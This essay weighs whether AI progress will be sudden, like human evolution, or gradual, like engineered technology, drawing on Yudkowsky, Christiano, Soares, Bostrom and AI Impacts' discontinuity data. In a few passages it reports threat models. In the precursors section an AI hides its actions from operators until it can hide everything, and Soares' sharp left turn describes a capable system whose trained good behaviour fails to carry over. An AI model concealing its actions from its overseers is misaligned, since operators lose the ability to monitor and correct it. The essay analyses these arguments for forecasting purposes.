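# Is AI development more like evolution or like engineered technology? The criteria for judging

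## The two comparisons and what would make one apt

Forecasters disagree about how suddenly artificial intelligence (AI) will pass human ability, and many of them argue from a comparison. Some compare AI to human evolution. The ancestors of chimpanzees and humans split about seven million years ago, which is recent compared with the hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution before that, and only the human line went on to build cities and nuclear reactors. Others compare AI to engineered technologies such as ships, engines and chess programs, which mostly improved steadily and rarely jumped in measured performance. A forecaster who compares AI to evolution tends to expect a sudden rise, while one who compares it to engineered technology expects a rise that people can watch as it happens.

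The argument became well known in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superior in a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the gradual view in 2018, and he and Yudkowsky debated it late in 2021. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why the answer matters. If the rise is gradual, governments will have warning, researchers can experiment on systems slightly below human level, and many companies and states will share in the outcome. If it is sudden, researchers must have their safety methods ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may control what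 follows.

### Measuring a takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Forecasters who argue from history care at least as much about the shape of the curve of AI ability over time. They base their expectations about that shape on a reference class, which is a set of past cases they judge similar enough to a new case to predict it.

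The main feature of shape is the discontinuity, an advance that puts a measure well above its past trend. A group of forecasting researchers described how to size one in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They take the record of some measure, fit a trend to it (usually a straight line or an exponential), and work out how many years of progress at the old rate a new data point represents. Then they subtract the years that actually passed:

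size of discontinuity = (gain since the last point ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. The group counts a discontinuity of more than ten years as substantial and one of a hundred years or more as large. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a jump worth a century of progress does not count as a discontinuity.

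The result depends on which trend the researcher fits. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds eleven jumps equal to more than ten years of progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumes a straight-line or exponential trend. It finds none when it assumes a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. The result also depends on the measure. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal prints a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, though someone with the right scale would have seen the same rate of growth in both years.

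For AI itself, two measures are now in common use. The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR tracks, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with 50% success. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Both move quickly, which makes large discontinuities hard to reach when jumps are sized in years of progress. If a quantity already doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a gain of about a thousandfold beyond the trend, so AI could change the world without ever producing one.

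Christiano's test is based on world economic output. In 2018 he predicted that output would complete a doubling within some four-year span before it first doubled within a single year, and he called this outcome a slow takeoff. World output now grows just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%.

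AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes two apparent historical exceptions to this pattern. World output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It probably also broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for that period are sparse. Yudkowsky objects to using output as the measure, because regulators can keep useful but imperfect AI off the market for years, so output might hardly grow while AI's abilities improve.

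### Why continuous does not mean slow

Continuous progress, meaning progress without large jumps, can still be very fast. Christiano illustrated this with some arithmetic in a comment on the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. In the example, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. The table below holds human output fixed at 100 and counts years from when AI output matches it.

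| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 1% |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| +1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes in the last row. In the four years before it, total output grows from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling, and any growth in human output would make up the difference. This economy passes the test for a slow takeoff, and AI grows at the same rate throughout. Yet two years before AI matches all human labour, it adds only about a tenth to what people produce. Christiano expects the real path to be more gradual than this, because people and AI systems produce more together than they would separately. But he put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at 40–50%, up from 30% when he proposed it, with nearly all of that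 probability on outcomes close to the boundary.

Other gradualist forecasts are just as steep. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that clearly superhuman systems would follow within another year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* classes the growth of world output over the past 10,000 years as "continuous, but fast" because it roughly follows a hyperbolic curve, even though the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on the scale of millennia.

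Some writers want to drop the word "slow" from "slow takeoff". In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner on average than a sharp one, because on the smooth path AI systems help build better AI systems throughout, while on the sharp path nobody seriously uses them for that until near the end. Yudkowsky (2021) thought this framing was disingenuous. In his view, the smooth curve starts to climb a little before the sharp one peaks but reaches its own peak later, so people who expect a smooth takeoff are predicting that the large impact will come later. They disagree about timing, but neither disputes that a curve without jumps can be steep.

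### How the three processes improve things

Natural selection improves organisms without planning, as inherited variations that help their carriers leave more descendants spread through a population. Engineers improve a technology by designing it for a purpose, testing it and copying what worked for others. Machine-learning researchers deliberately choose a network's design, data and computing budget, then use an automatic procedure to adjust the network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Both comparisons look natural partly because AI development combines deliberate design with an automatic search without foresight.

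The outer process searches for a design, and the inner process is what that search produces, which may itself learn. In evolution, the outer process is natural selection and the inner one is a brain. In shipbuilding, the outer process is the shipwrights' work, and it produces a ship, which does not learn. In AI, the outer process is researchers together with training, and the inner one is the trained model.

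Not everyone draws the line for AI in that place. Steven Byrnes treats training as the counterpart of a brain's own learning and puts only the human search for designs in the outer layer. The forum essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* rejects the two-layer picture for AI. In evolution, each brain starts from scratch and learns for a lifetime, and what it learned is lost before evolution takes one small step. AI training has no such reset. Where a forecaster draws the line determines which facts about evolution seem to have an AI counterpart, so a comparison that leaves the line vague can be used to support almost any conclusion.

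### When a likeness supports a prediction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the premises of an argument from analogy are that a source resembles a target in some known respects and that the source has a further feature. The conclusion is that the target probably has that feature too. Here the source is human evolution or the history of technology, the target is AI, and the further feature is a sudden or a steady rise.

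Counting likenesses does not show whether such an argument is good. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but nobody infers from this that congruent line segments gather in groups. The psychologist Dedre Gentner makes the related point in *Analogy* (2025) that two things can be analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, even if their parts look nothing alike.

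Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, argued in 1966 that an analogy needs causal connections within the source and the target as well as likenesses between them. The features that the two cases share must help cause the feature that the forecaster wants to carry over. Her condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning and laboratory electricity already shared twelve other properties. He knew of no cause linking those twelve to attraction by points, but his reasoning was still sound because the correlation was so strong.

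In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), which proposes a general theory of analogical arguments, Paul Bartha loosens Hesse's condition. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one. The connection can be a cause, a proof or a strong statistical pattern. He also requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

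Franklin's exception does little to help the comparison with evolution. Technology has left many measured trends, so a forecaster can look for features that accompany smooth progress even before anyone knows why they do. Humans evolved only once, and a single case can't show a correlation, so anyone who argues from it needs a mechanism. For choosing a reference class, then, a shared feature supports a forecast about AI only if it helped make progress sudden or steady in the earlier case and could work the same way in AI.

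A shared feature can make an analogy's conclusion more or less likely, so a similarity can weaken the argument. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay used microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes to argue for simple life on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument is stronger for the ancient planet, because cold makes life less likely.

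Brains and AI models are alike in both relevant and irrelevant ways. In both, larger systems tend to be more capable. This is relevant because if ability climbs steeply with size, a developer who quickly makes a model much bigger could produce a sudden jump. But a relevant likeness may still not be enough to establish the conclusion. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that if increasing size were such an easy way to gain ability, developers would have done it long before human level. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that behaves intelligently across many domains.) An irrelevant likeness is that artificial networks have for many years had nearly as many connections per neuron as the human brain. Nobody has offered a reason why that number should make progress smooth or abrupt.

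Even a good analogy gives limited support. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran observed that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and that people therefore tend to use them in fields they do not yet understand well.

### From a list of likenesses to five criteria

Around the end of 2021, a researcher with a background in physics posted a survey on an online forum of the similarities and differences between evolution and AI that earlier posts and comments had proposed. The researcher scored each one from one to five for how certain they were of its classification, and sorted them by level, meaning the outer process, the inner process, or the effects on the world.

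| Feature | Classed as | Certainty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level intelligence arose quickly by evolutionary standards | likeness | 4 | effect |
| Evolution's total computation gives an upper bound on what AI needs | likeness | 4 | inner and outer |
| Accumulating culture can release unused ability all at once | likeness | 3 | outer and effect |
| Blind evolution found general intelligence, so the search cannot be too hard | likeness | 4 | outer |
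| A small change past a threshold can have large results | likeness | 4 | outer and effect |
| Neuron counts are a rough guide to ability | likeness | 4 | inner |
| Specialised parts make up the learning system | likeness | 2 | inner and outer |
| People design AI's training environment | difference | 2 | inner |
| Skills appear in another order, with language early in AI | difference | 1 | inner |
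| Survival demands many skills, an AI's training task few | difference | 3 | inner and outer |
| Selection pressures shift, while developers always want usefulness | difference | 4 | outer |
| Useful data are scarcer for AI | difference | 2 | inner |
| Brains use far less energy | difference | 3 | inner |
| AI can copy itself, run faster and improve its own design | difference | 5 | inner and outer |

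The list covers the debate fairly, although one entry is out of date because developers now train general-purpose models on a huge range of tasks. However, the scores measure the wrong thing for a forecast. A four means that the survey's author felt fairly sure that evolution and AI are alike, or unlike, in some respect. It does not show how much that similarity or difference affects how suddenly AI progresses. The brain's energy efficiency, for example, scores higher than the supply of data, but it has no clear connection with a jump in ability. The survey's author did not settle how to weight the entries, and thought evolution more useful for showing that an outcome is plausible than for putting numbers on it.

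Five features are better candidates for criteria, because each comes with a mechanism that could make progress smoother or more abrupt. The first is whether the process optimizes for the ability forecasters care about or produces it as a side effect, which can lag for a long time and then improve rapidly. The second is competition, meaning how many developers are working on the same problem, and therefore whether the leader's system replaces a rival's slightly worse one or nothing at all.

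The third criterion is feedback, or how soon developers learn whether a change worked. Quick results let them improve in small steps, while slow ones let errors and untried ideas pile up. The fourth is observability, or whether people can see and use the systems that come before the powerful one, so that they notice capability rising. The last is self-improvement, or whether the products of the process speed up the process itself. An AI system can work on its successor, whereas a ship does not design the next ship and a brain had no way to redesign brains.

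## The case that AI development resembles evolution

An argument from a single case needs a mechanism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have offered one. They think a small change to a mind's design can make it far more capable, and their main evidence is human evolution. If they are right, AI developers could also come upon such a change, even though they work quite differently from natural selection.

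### The hominid variation argument

The hominid variation argument, named after the family of humans, the other great apes and their extinct relatives, starts from how little humans differ from chimpanzees. Natural selection has had only a few hundred thousand generations to act since the two lines split seven million years ago. In 1975 Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson compared the temperatures at which paired strands of DNA separate. Pairs of one human and one chimpanzee strand separated at a temperature about 1°C lower than pairs of human strands did, which implied that the two species' DNA differs by about 1%. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Great Apes* reports their explanation for how such a small difference could produce such different animals. A mutation that changes when a gene is active, for instance at another stage of development, can reshape a body without altering much DNA.

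The 1% figure covers only single-letter differences in stretches of DNA that line up. Complete ape genomes have since shown that more than a tenth of the sequence has no simple one-to-one match between the species. Much of that is repetitive DNA, and nobody yet knows how many of the differences matter to the brain.

Human and chimpanzee brains differ more in size than in structure. A human brain averages about 1,350 cubic centimetres, roughly three and a half times the chimpanzee average of a little under 400. Humans have roughly 86 billion neurons, and estimates for chimpanzees are around 28 billion. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. The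 wiring differs somewhat, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, which is far beyond what chimpanzees can do.

In a running commentary on Paul Christiano's case for gradual progress, published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that there must be some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain that opens up many new fields at once. Natural selection changes a species by adding genes, and not many at a time. It shaped early human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other. Those brains later coped with nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, though no ancestor had ever left more descendants by being good at metallurgy. Many abilities therefore came as a package, produced by a limited number of genetic changes.

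He presents this as a claim about design space, the set of all possible minds, in which similar designs lie close together. In some places, a small change in design produces a much more capable mind. Because this is a fact about the designs, it should hold for engineers as well as for natural selection.

Yudkowsky disputes the common intuition that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least a tenth of the impact, and says he has trouble thinking of a clear case where this is true. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added only a little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. He picked these examples because they jumped, so they show that jumps happen but not how common they are.

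### Why the argument survives an evolution with no such aim

Christiano replies that natural selection was not selecting for useful general ability until late in human evolution, so the suddenness may reflect a change in what it selected for. Yudkowsky agrees that neither chimpanzees nor humans came from a process that rewarded generality, and that the curve should look somewhat different when developers pursue generality deliberately. But he denies that this difference makes smooth progress the default expectation again. If a blind process found a very capable design while selecting for something else, people looking for such a design can find it too. He argues that to expect smooth progress, Christiano has to suppose that AI will first pass through systems general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to go much further, a stage that nothing in the human record suggests.

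The forum post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives a more careful version of the same argument. Natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, both proceed by small changes, guided only by nearby options. Such methods are the least likely to cause leaps themselves, so if one of them produced a rapid rise in ability, there are probably points where a small change in design brings a large gain. The post calls this small but positive evidence for sudden progress in AI. A commenter answered that if selection for general intelligence began only with the hominids, the rise since then could have been continuous and merely fast by evolutionary standards.

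The size of a step also depends on whether one counts genes or computation. A few mutations that prolong brain growth could triple the number of neurons, which is a tiny change in the genome but a larger one in computation. An AI developer who triples the size of a model has to pay for the chips. The human case is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the genetic figures suggest.

Yudkowsky also conceded in 2021 that gradient descent can become competent in some fields by another route. It can absorb shallow patterns from huge datasets far faster than natural selection can encode information in genes, which made models such as GPT-3, an early large language model, broader but stupider than an animal at a similar stage. He said then that nobody had seen a system intermediate in generality between those models and humans. Language models have since become useful across a wide range of paid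 work, which partly fills that gap. This does not affect his claim that a human-like design exists to be found, but it is no longer safe to assume that developers will find it before they find anything else of great value.

### What human evolution implies about returns

An abrupt rise would also require that minds not become much harder to improve as they get better. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to infer from the fossil record whether this holds. He asked about returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much additional ability comes from a larger brain, a better-organised brain, or more time under selection.

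He observes that brain size did not have to increase a hundredfold between *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and modern humans. He puts the increase at fourfold, slightly above the measured ratio, but the argument works as well with three and a half. This counts against the view that every further gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. He acknowledges that it is little help in making numerical estimates, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how the brain works and not in its size.

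A second inference comes from the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Natural selection tends to divide energy so that a little more would help an animal leave descendants about equally whether it went to the brain or the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink, much as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky concludes that better-organised brains made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is plausible but does not necessarily follow, because a richer diet could also have encouraged growth by making energy easier to get.

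He then looks at timing. If improvement had become much harder at each stage, the later stages should have taken far longer. The figures below are rounded, and brain size varied a good deal within each species.

| Species | First appears, years ago | Typical brain volume, cm³ |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | 4.2 million | 450 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million | 900 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 1,350 |

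Hominid brains grew by about 450 cubic centimetres over the first 2.3 million years and by about the same amount over the next 1.6 million. That fits Yudkowsky's description of the curve as linear or slightly steeper. But volume is only a stand-in for ability, and selection on brains probably grew stronger as hominids came to depend on them more. The faster growth might therefore reflect stronger selection rather than better returns.

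Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, and uses population genetics to limit how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises its carriers' average number of descendants by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If successive improvements to the brain had kept losing value like this, human evolution would have nearly stopped. This limit applies to gains in the number of descendants, not directly to gains in intelligence. If people strongly preferred clever mates, for example, small gains in cleverness could have brought much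 larger benefits than they would for a machine working on a scientific problem.

Yudkowsky then argues that engineers should find most steps easier than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to *Homo erectus* and under two million to get from there to modern humans. He would therefore be astonished if people took eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. This part of the paper bears most directly on takeoff, but it is also the weakest, because it assumes that AI will pass through a stage resembling an early human. He says that if such a delay did occur, he would suppose the first AI had matched *Homo erectus* by a quite different route, as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. Developers have taken a different route,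 since AI models mastered written language before they could handle objects as well as an ape can.

The paper also considers the argument that the human advantage was a one-time gain, because language let people pool knowledge across populations and generations, and a species can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky finds this more persuasive than the idea that humans have already reached the limit of general thinking. But he replies that such a young species is unlikely to be 99% of the way over any threshold, so minds that could copy themselves and share skills directly might still gain a great deal.

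He reasons that if a steady, unplanned process got steady returns, minds able to improve their own design should improve faster and faster. This conclusion depends on whether AI improves its own development, and evolution can't provide evidence about that.

### Whether the evidence is only luck

All of these inferences assume that what happened on Earth was reasonably typical. A well-known reason to doubt this is that anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) imagine one universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence and another in which only one in 10^1000 does. Every civilisation in either universe will find that evolution produced its ancestors. The existence of humans therefore cannot, by itself, show that there is a short path to intelligence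 for engineers to find.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which a coin toss can illustrate. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. You find yourself in one of the first ten. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads but only one in a hundred after tails, so your room number makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours worlds with more observers. That makes tails a hundred times as likely before you see your room number, so once you see it, heads and tails are equally likely.

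The self-indication assumption favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily, since they contain far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption can outweigh almost any contrary evidence, which many people will count against it. So they also ask what we can learn without it.

Their answer relies on animals outside the human line. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, and elephants, which split about 100 million years ago, are clever too. Such abilities therefore cannot be extraordinarily hard to evolve once primitive nervous systems exist.

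The animal evidence doesn't settle how hard it is to get from clever animals to humans, and Earth has only one example of that step. In slides from a talk on the subject, Shulman describes several possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the step up from chimpanzees, crows and octopuses may be hard. The ancient wormlike ancestor these animals share may also have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case even the octopus owes its brain to the same luck. The lack of other human-level species is only weak evidence that the step is hard, since humans have killed off or displaced potential rivals.

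Timing narrows the possibilities further. Suppose evolution had to complete several hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where evolution finishes in time, the steps will tend to be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history, even if some are much harder than others. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the roughly six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Even one would be surprising, because if seven hard steps had to fit into 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given step took less than seven million years is under 1%.

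The observer problem is therefore serious for claims about the origin of life or of nervous systems, but much less so for the step from ape to human, on which Yudkowsky relies. However, this reply does more to show that human-level AI is feasible than that it will arrive suddenly. Shulman and Bostrom picture easily evolved intelligence as a smooth path of incremental improvements. Yudkowsky can accept that path, because he claims that small steps along it had very unequal effects, but he needs the hominid variation argument to show that they did.

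### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares turned the comparison into a prediction about how AI will fail. He expects some team will eventually build a system that generalises to tasks quite unlike those it was trained on, much as people reached the Moon though their ancestors were never selected for rocket engineering. The system would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. He calls this the sharp left turn, and expects that the system's abilities would leap ahead while the good behaviour its makers had trained into it would not keep up.

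Human evolution illustrates both halves of the prediction. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and the apes acquired hunger and sexual desire. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they did not make it their goal, and they invented contraception. Soares illustrates the leap in ability with measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, in which human machines abruptly overtook every other animal. He explains the leap by what he calls an attractor well. Many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system under pressure to do well at enough of them will tend to slide towards general competence. The tasks give no such common push towards the goals people want.

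Soares adds that the leap does not require AI to improve itself, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds. But his measures are an awkward choice, because the sudden rise in airspeed came with aircraft, about 300,000 years after the first *Homo sapiens* and long after the change in brains. That gap favours the AI researcher Quintin Pope's explanation that accumulated culture produced most of the leap. Soares mentions this reply among others and says he is summarising his position, not arguing for it. He also concedes that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already available. He says a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, or seeing AI cross certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn.

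### Grown and not designed

In their 2025 book, whose second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for classing AI with evolved things. Engineers write the procedure that trains a model, but the procedure sets the model's billions of internal numbers. Nobody chooses these numbers one by one or can say in detail what they do, whereas a shipwright knows what each part of a ship is for. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), another of the book's online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people could come to understand intelligence, but that AI today looks more like alchemy than chemistry.

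This helps explain why developers might be surprised by what a model can do, but whether it makes jumps more likely is a separate question. The post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* objects to the book's comparison of training with natural selection, arguing that training a model for a particular task is closer to what breeders do. Breeders also grow their animals without knowing what most of the genes do, yet they have raised the milk yield of dairy cows gradually over many decades.

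On takeoff, Yudkowsky and Soares now argue mainly from thresholds. They use the example of a nuclear reactor, as Yudkowsky did in 2013. Each neutron in a reactor can release more neutrons by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one successor on average, and grows if it leads to slightly more than one. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the average was only 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Human ancestors' brains likewise changed gradually, yet a huge gap opened between humans and other apes. On whether AI will cross such a threshold, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says "Probably."

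Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the comparison reveals little about where a threshold lies. They write that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that AI might need a new architecture and another decade of research. Their own figures are evidence against size alone being enough. They put GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or more than six successive triplings. Each generation was markedly more capable than the last, but none surpassed its predecessor by as much as humans surpassed chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that something else may be missing, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and that AI's other abilities might suddenly become far more useful once developers supply it. They also note that language,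 which may have been the threshold for humans, need not be one for AI, since AI models have had it from early on.

They no longer rest their main case on any of this. They argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, and that a possible threshold matters because it would leave people less time to act. They compare someone who waits for AI to be slightly better than humans at everything to an observer of early hominids making fire who asks to be woken when the hominids are halfway to the Moon.

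## The case that AI development resembles ordinary technology

In arguing for gradual progress, Paul Christiano takes AI to be like most things people build, which exist in a poor form before a good one. He starts from the possibility that weaker systems will already have changed the world by the time someone finds a small design change that makes AI far more capable, in which case the change would matter less.

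### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that making a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than making the thing itself. If many people want the original and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. He therefore expects somebody to have a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one, and he expects the earlier system to bring almost as much economic growth and military power.

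He supports this with an economic argument. Suppose a developer could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum should have bought an AI that could transform the world without taking it over. Half a year of enormous profits would have repaid the cost, so someone would have funded the weaker system first. This assumes that half the money buys roughly half the result, and that rival investors have enough money and act quickly enough to take the opportunity.

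In the 2021 transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano described what this would look like in a single field. He expected AI's output to grow until it matched human output, and estimated that its impact would then double in about a year, not weeks. In programming, he expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and a large speed-up in programmers' work well before anything drastic happened. That forecast has held up, as the early assistants were poor and programmers now rely on their successors every day.

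### Precursors with almost none of the effect

Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions come first but argues that they need not matter. He cites cases like AlphaGo, where a small addition to a technology brought a large gain in ability. He also points out that a gain in ability can have little effect until it crosses some threshold in the outside world. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because most of the wait is for approval.

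His historical cases do not all support him equally well. As he points out, the Wright brothers' prototypes before 1903 were kites and gliders, not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower, so powered flight did arrive all at once. Its effects came more gradually. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909, and that the first planes travelled only hundreds of feet. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic was in 1919, and airlines began regular transatlantic passenger flights only in 1939.

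Yudkowsky is also right that nobody was using a close precursor of Bitcoin a year before it appeared. But early Bitcoin was itself a much less useful precursor of today's Bitcoin. It began in January 2009 as a hobby for a few enthusiasts, and more than a year passed before someone made the first well-known purchase with it, paying 10,000 coins for two pizzas.

He also asks where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Book Stacks Unlimited sold books online before Amazon opened in 1995, and it ended up with almost nothing. But a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, and a small rival can lose nearly all of those profits to the winner. Online shopping as a whole grew over decades.

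AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits his argument better. He says AlphaFold 2, from 2020, was the first version good enough to replace other ways of finding a protein's shape. Everyone in the field could see the 2018 version, but it had little of AlphaFold 2's effect.

In most of these cases, the first working version did little, and the large effect came from a long run of improvements. This weakens the cases as evidence for a sudden takeoff. It is also a problem for Christiano's forecast, which requires the slightly worse AI to change the world, as most of these early versions did not. The cases are still consistent with his forecast because the improvements took years, but an AI developer who can multiply a model's computing power within months may not need that long.

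### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts tried to count jumps in technological progress rather than argue from favourite examples. The group gathered suspected cases, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from its own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which it offered a bounty in 2015. For each case it chose measures with good historical records and measured any jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. The work covered 38 trends in about 21 areas.

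| | More than 10 years | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Only ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missiles.

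The first nuclear weapons caused one of the biggest sudden jumps in technological progress. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT had risen from about 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. In 1945 it rose another eleven doublings to about 4,500, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress. Grace suggests several possible reasons. Physicists had only recently discovered the energy source, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material. Measured by explosive force per dollar, however, the first nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance, though the evidence on cost is weak.

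The first non-stop Atlantic flight caused a jump for a different reason. At 106 knots it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, and it put the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed could not affect the Atlantic record until one had the range to cross, so sixteen years of small improvements entered the record at once. Grace calculates that if the Wright Flyer had been able to make the crossing, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The record for airspeed itself, which has no such threshold, contains just one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

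Such jumps are easier to foresee than nuclear weapons were. A missile must be launched at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so anyone watching rockets gain speed in the 1950s could have predicted that the delivery record would leap when they reached that range. AI may have similar thresholds. A system that can do most of a job but not finish it may add little to economic output until it can finish, and its improvements would then appear in the figures all at once.

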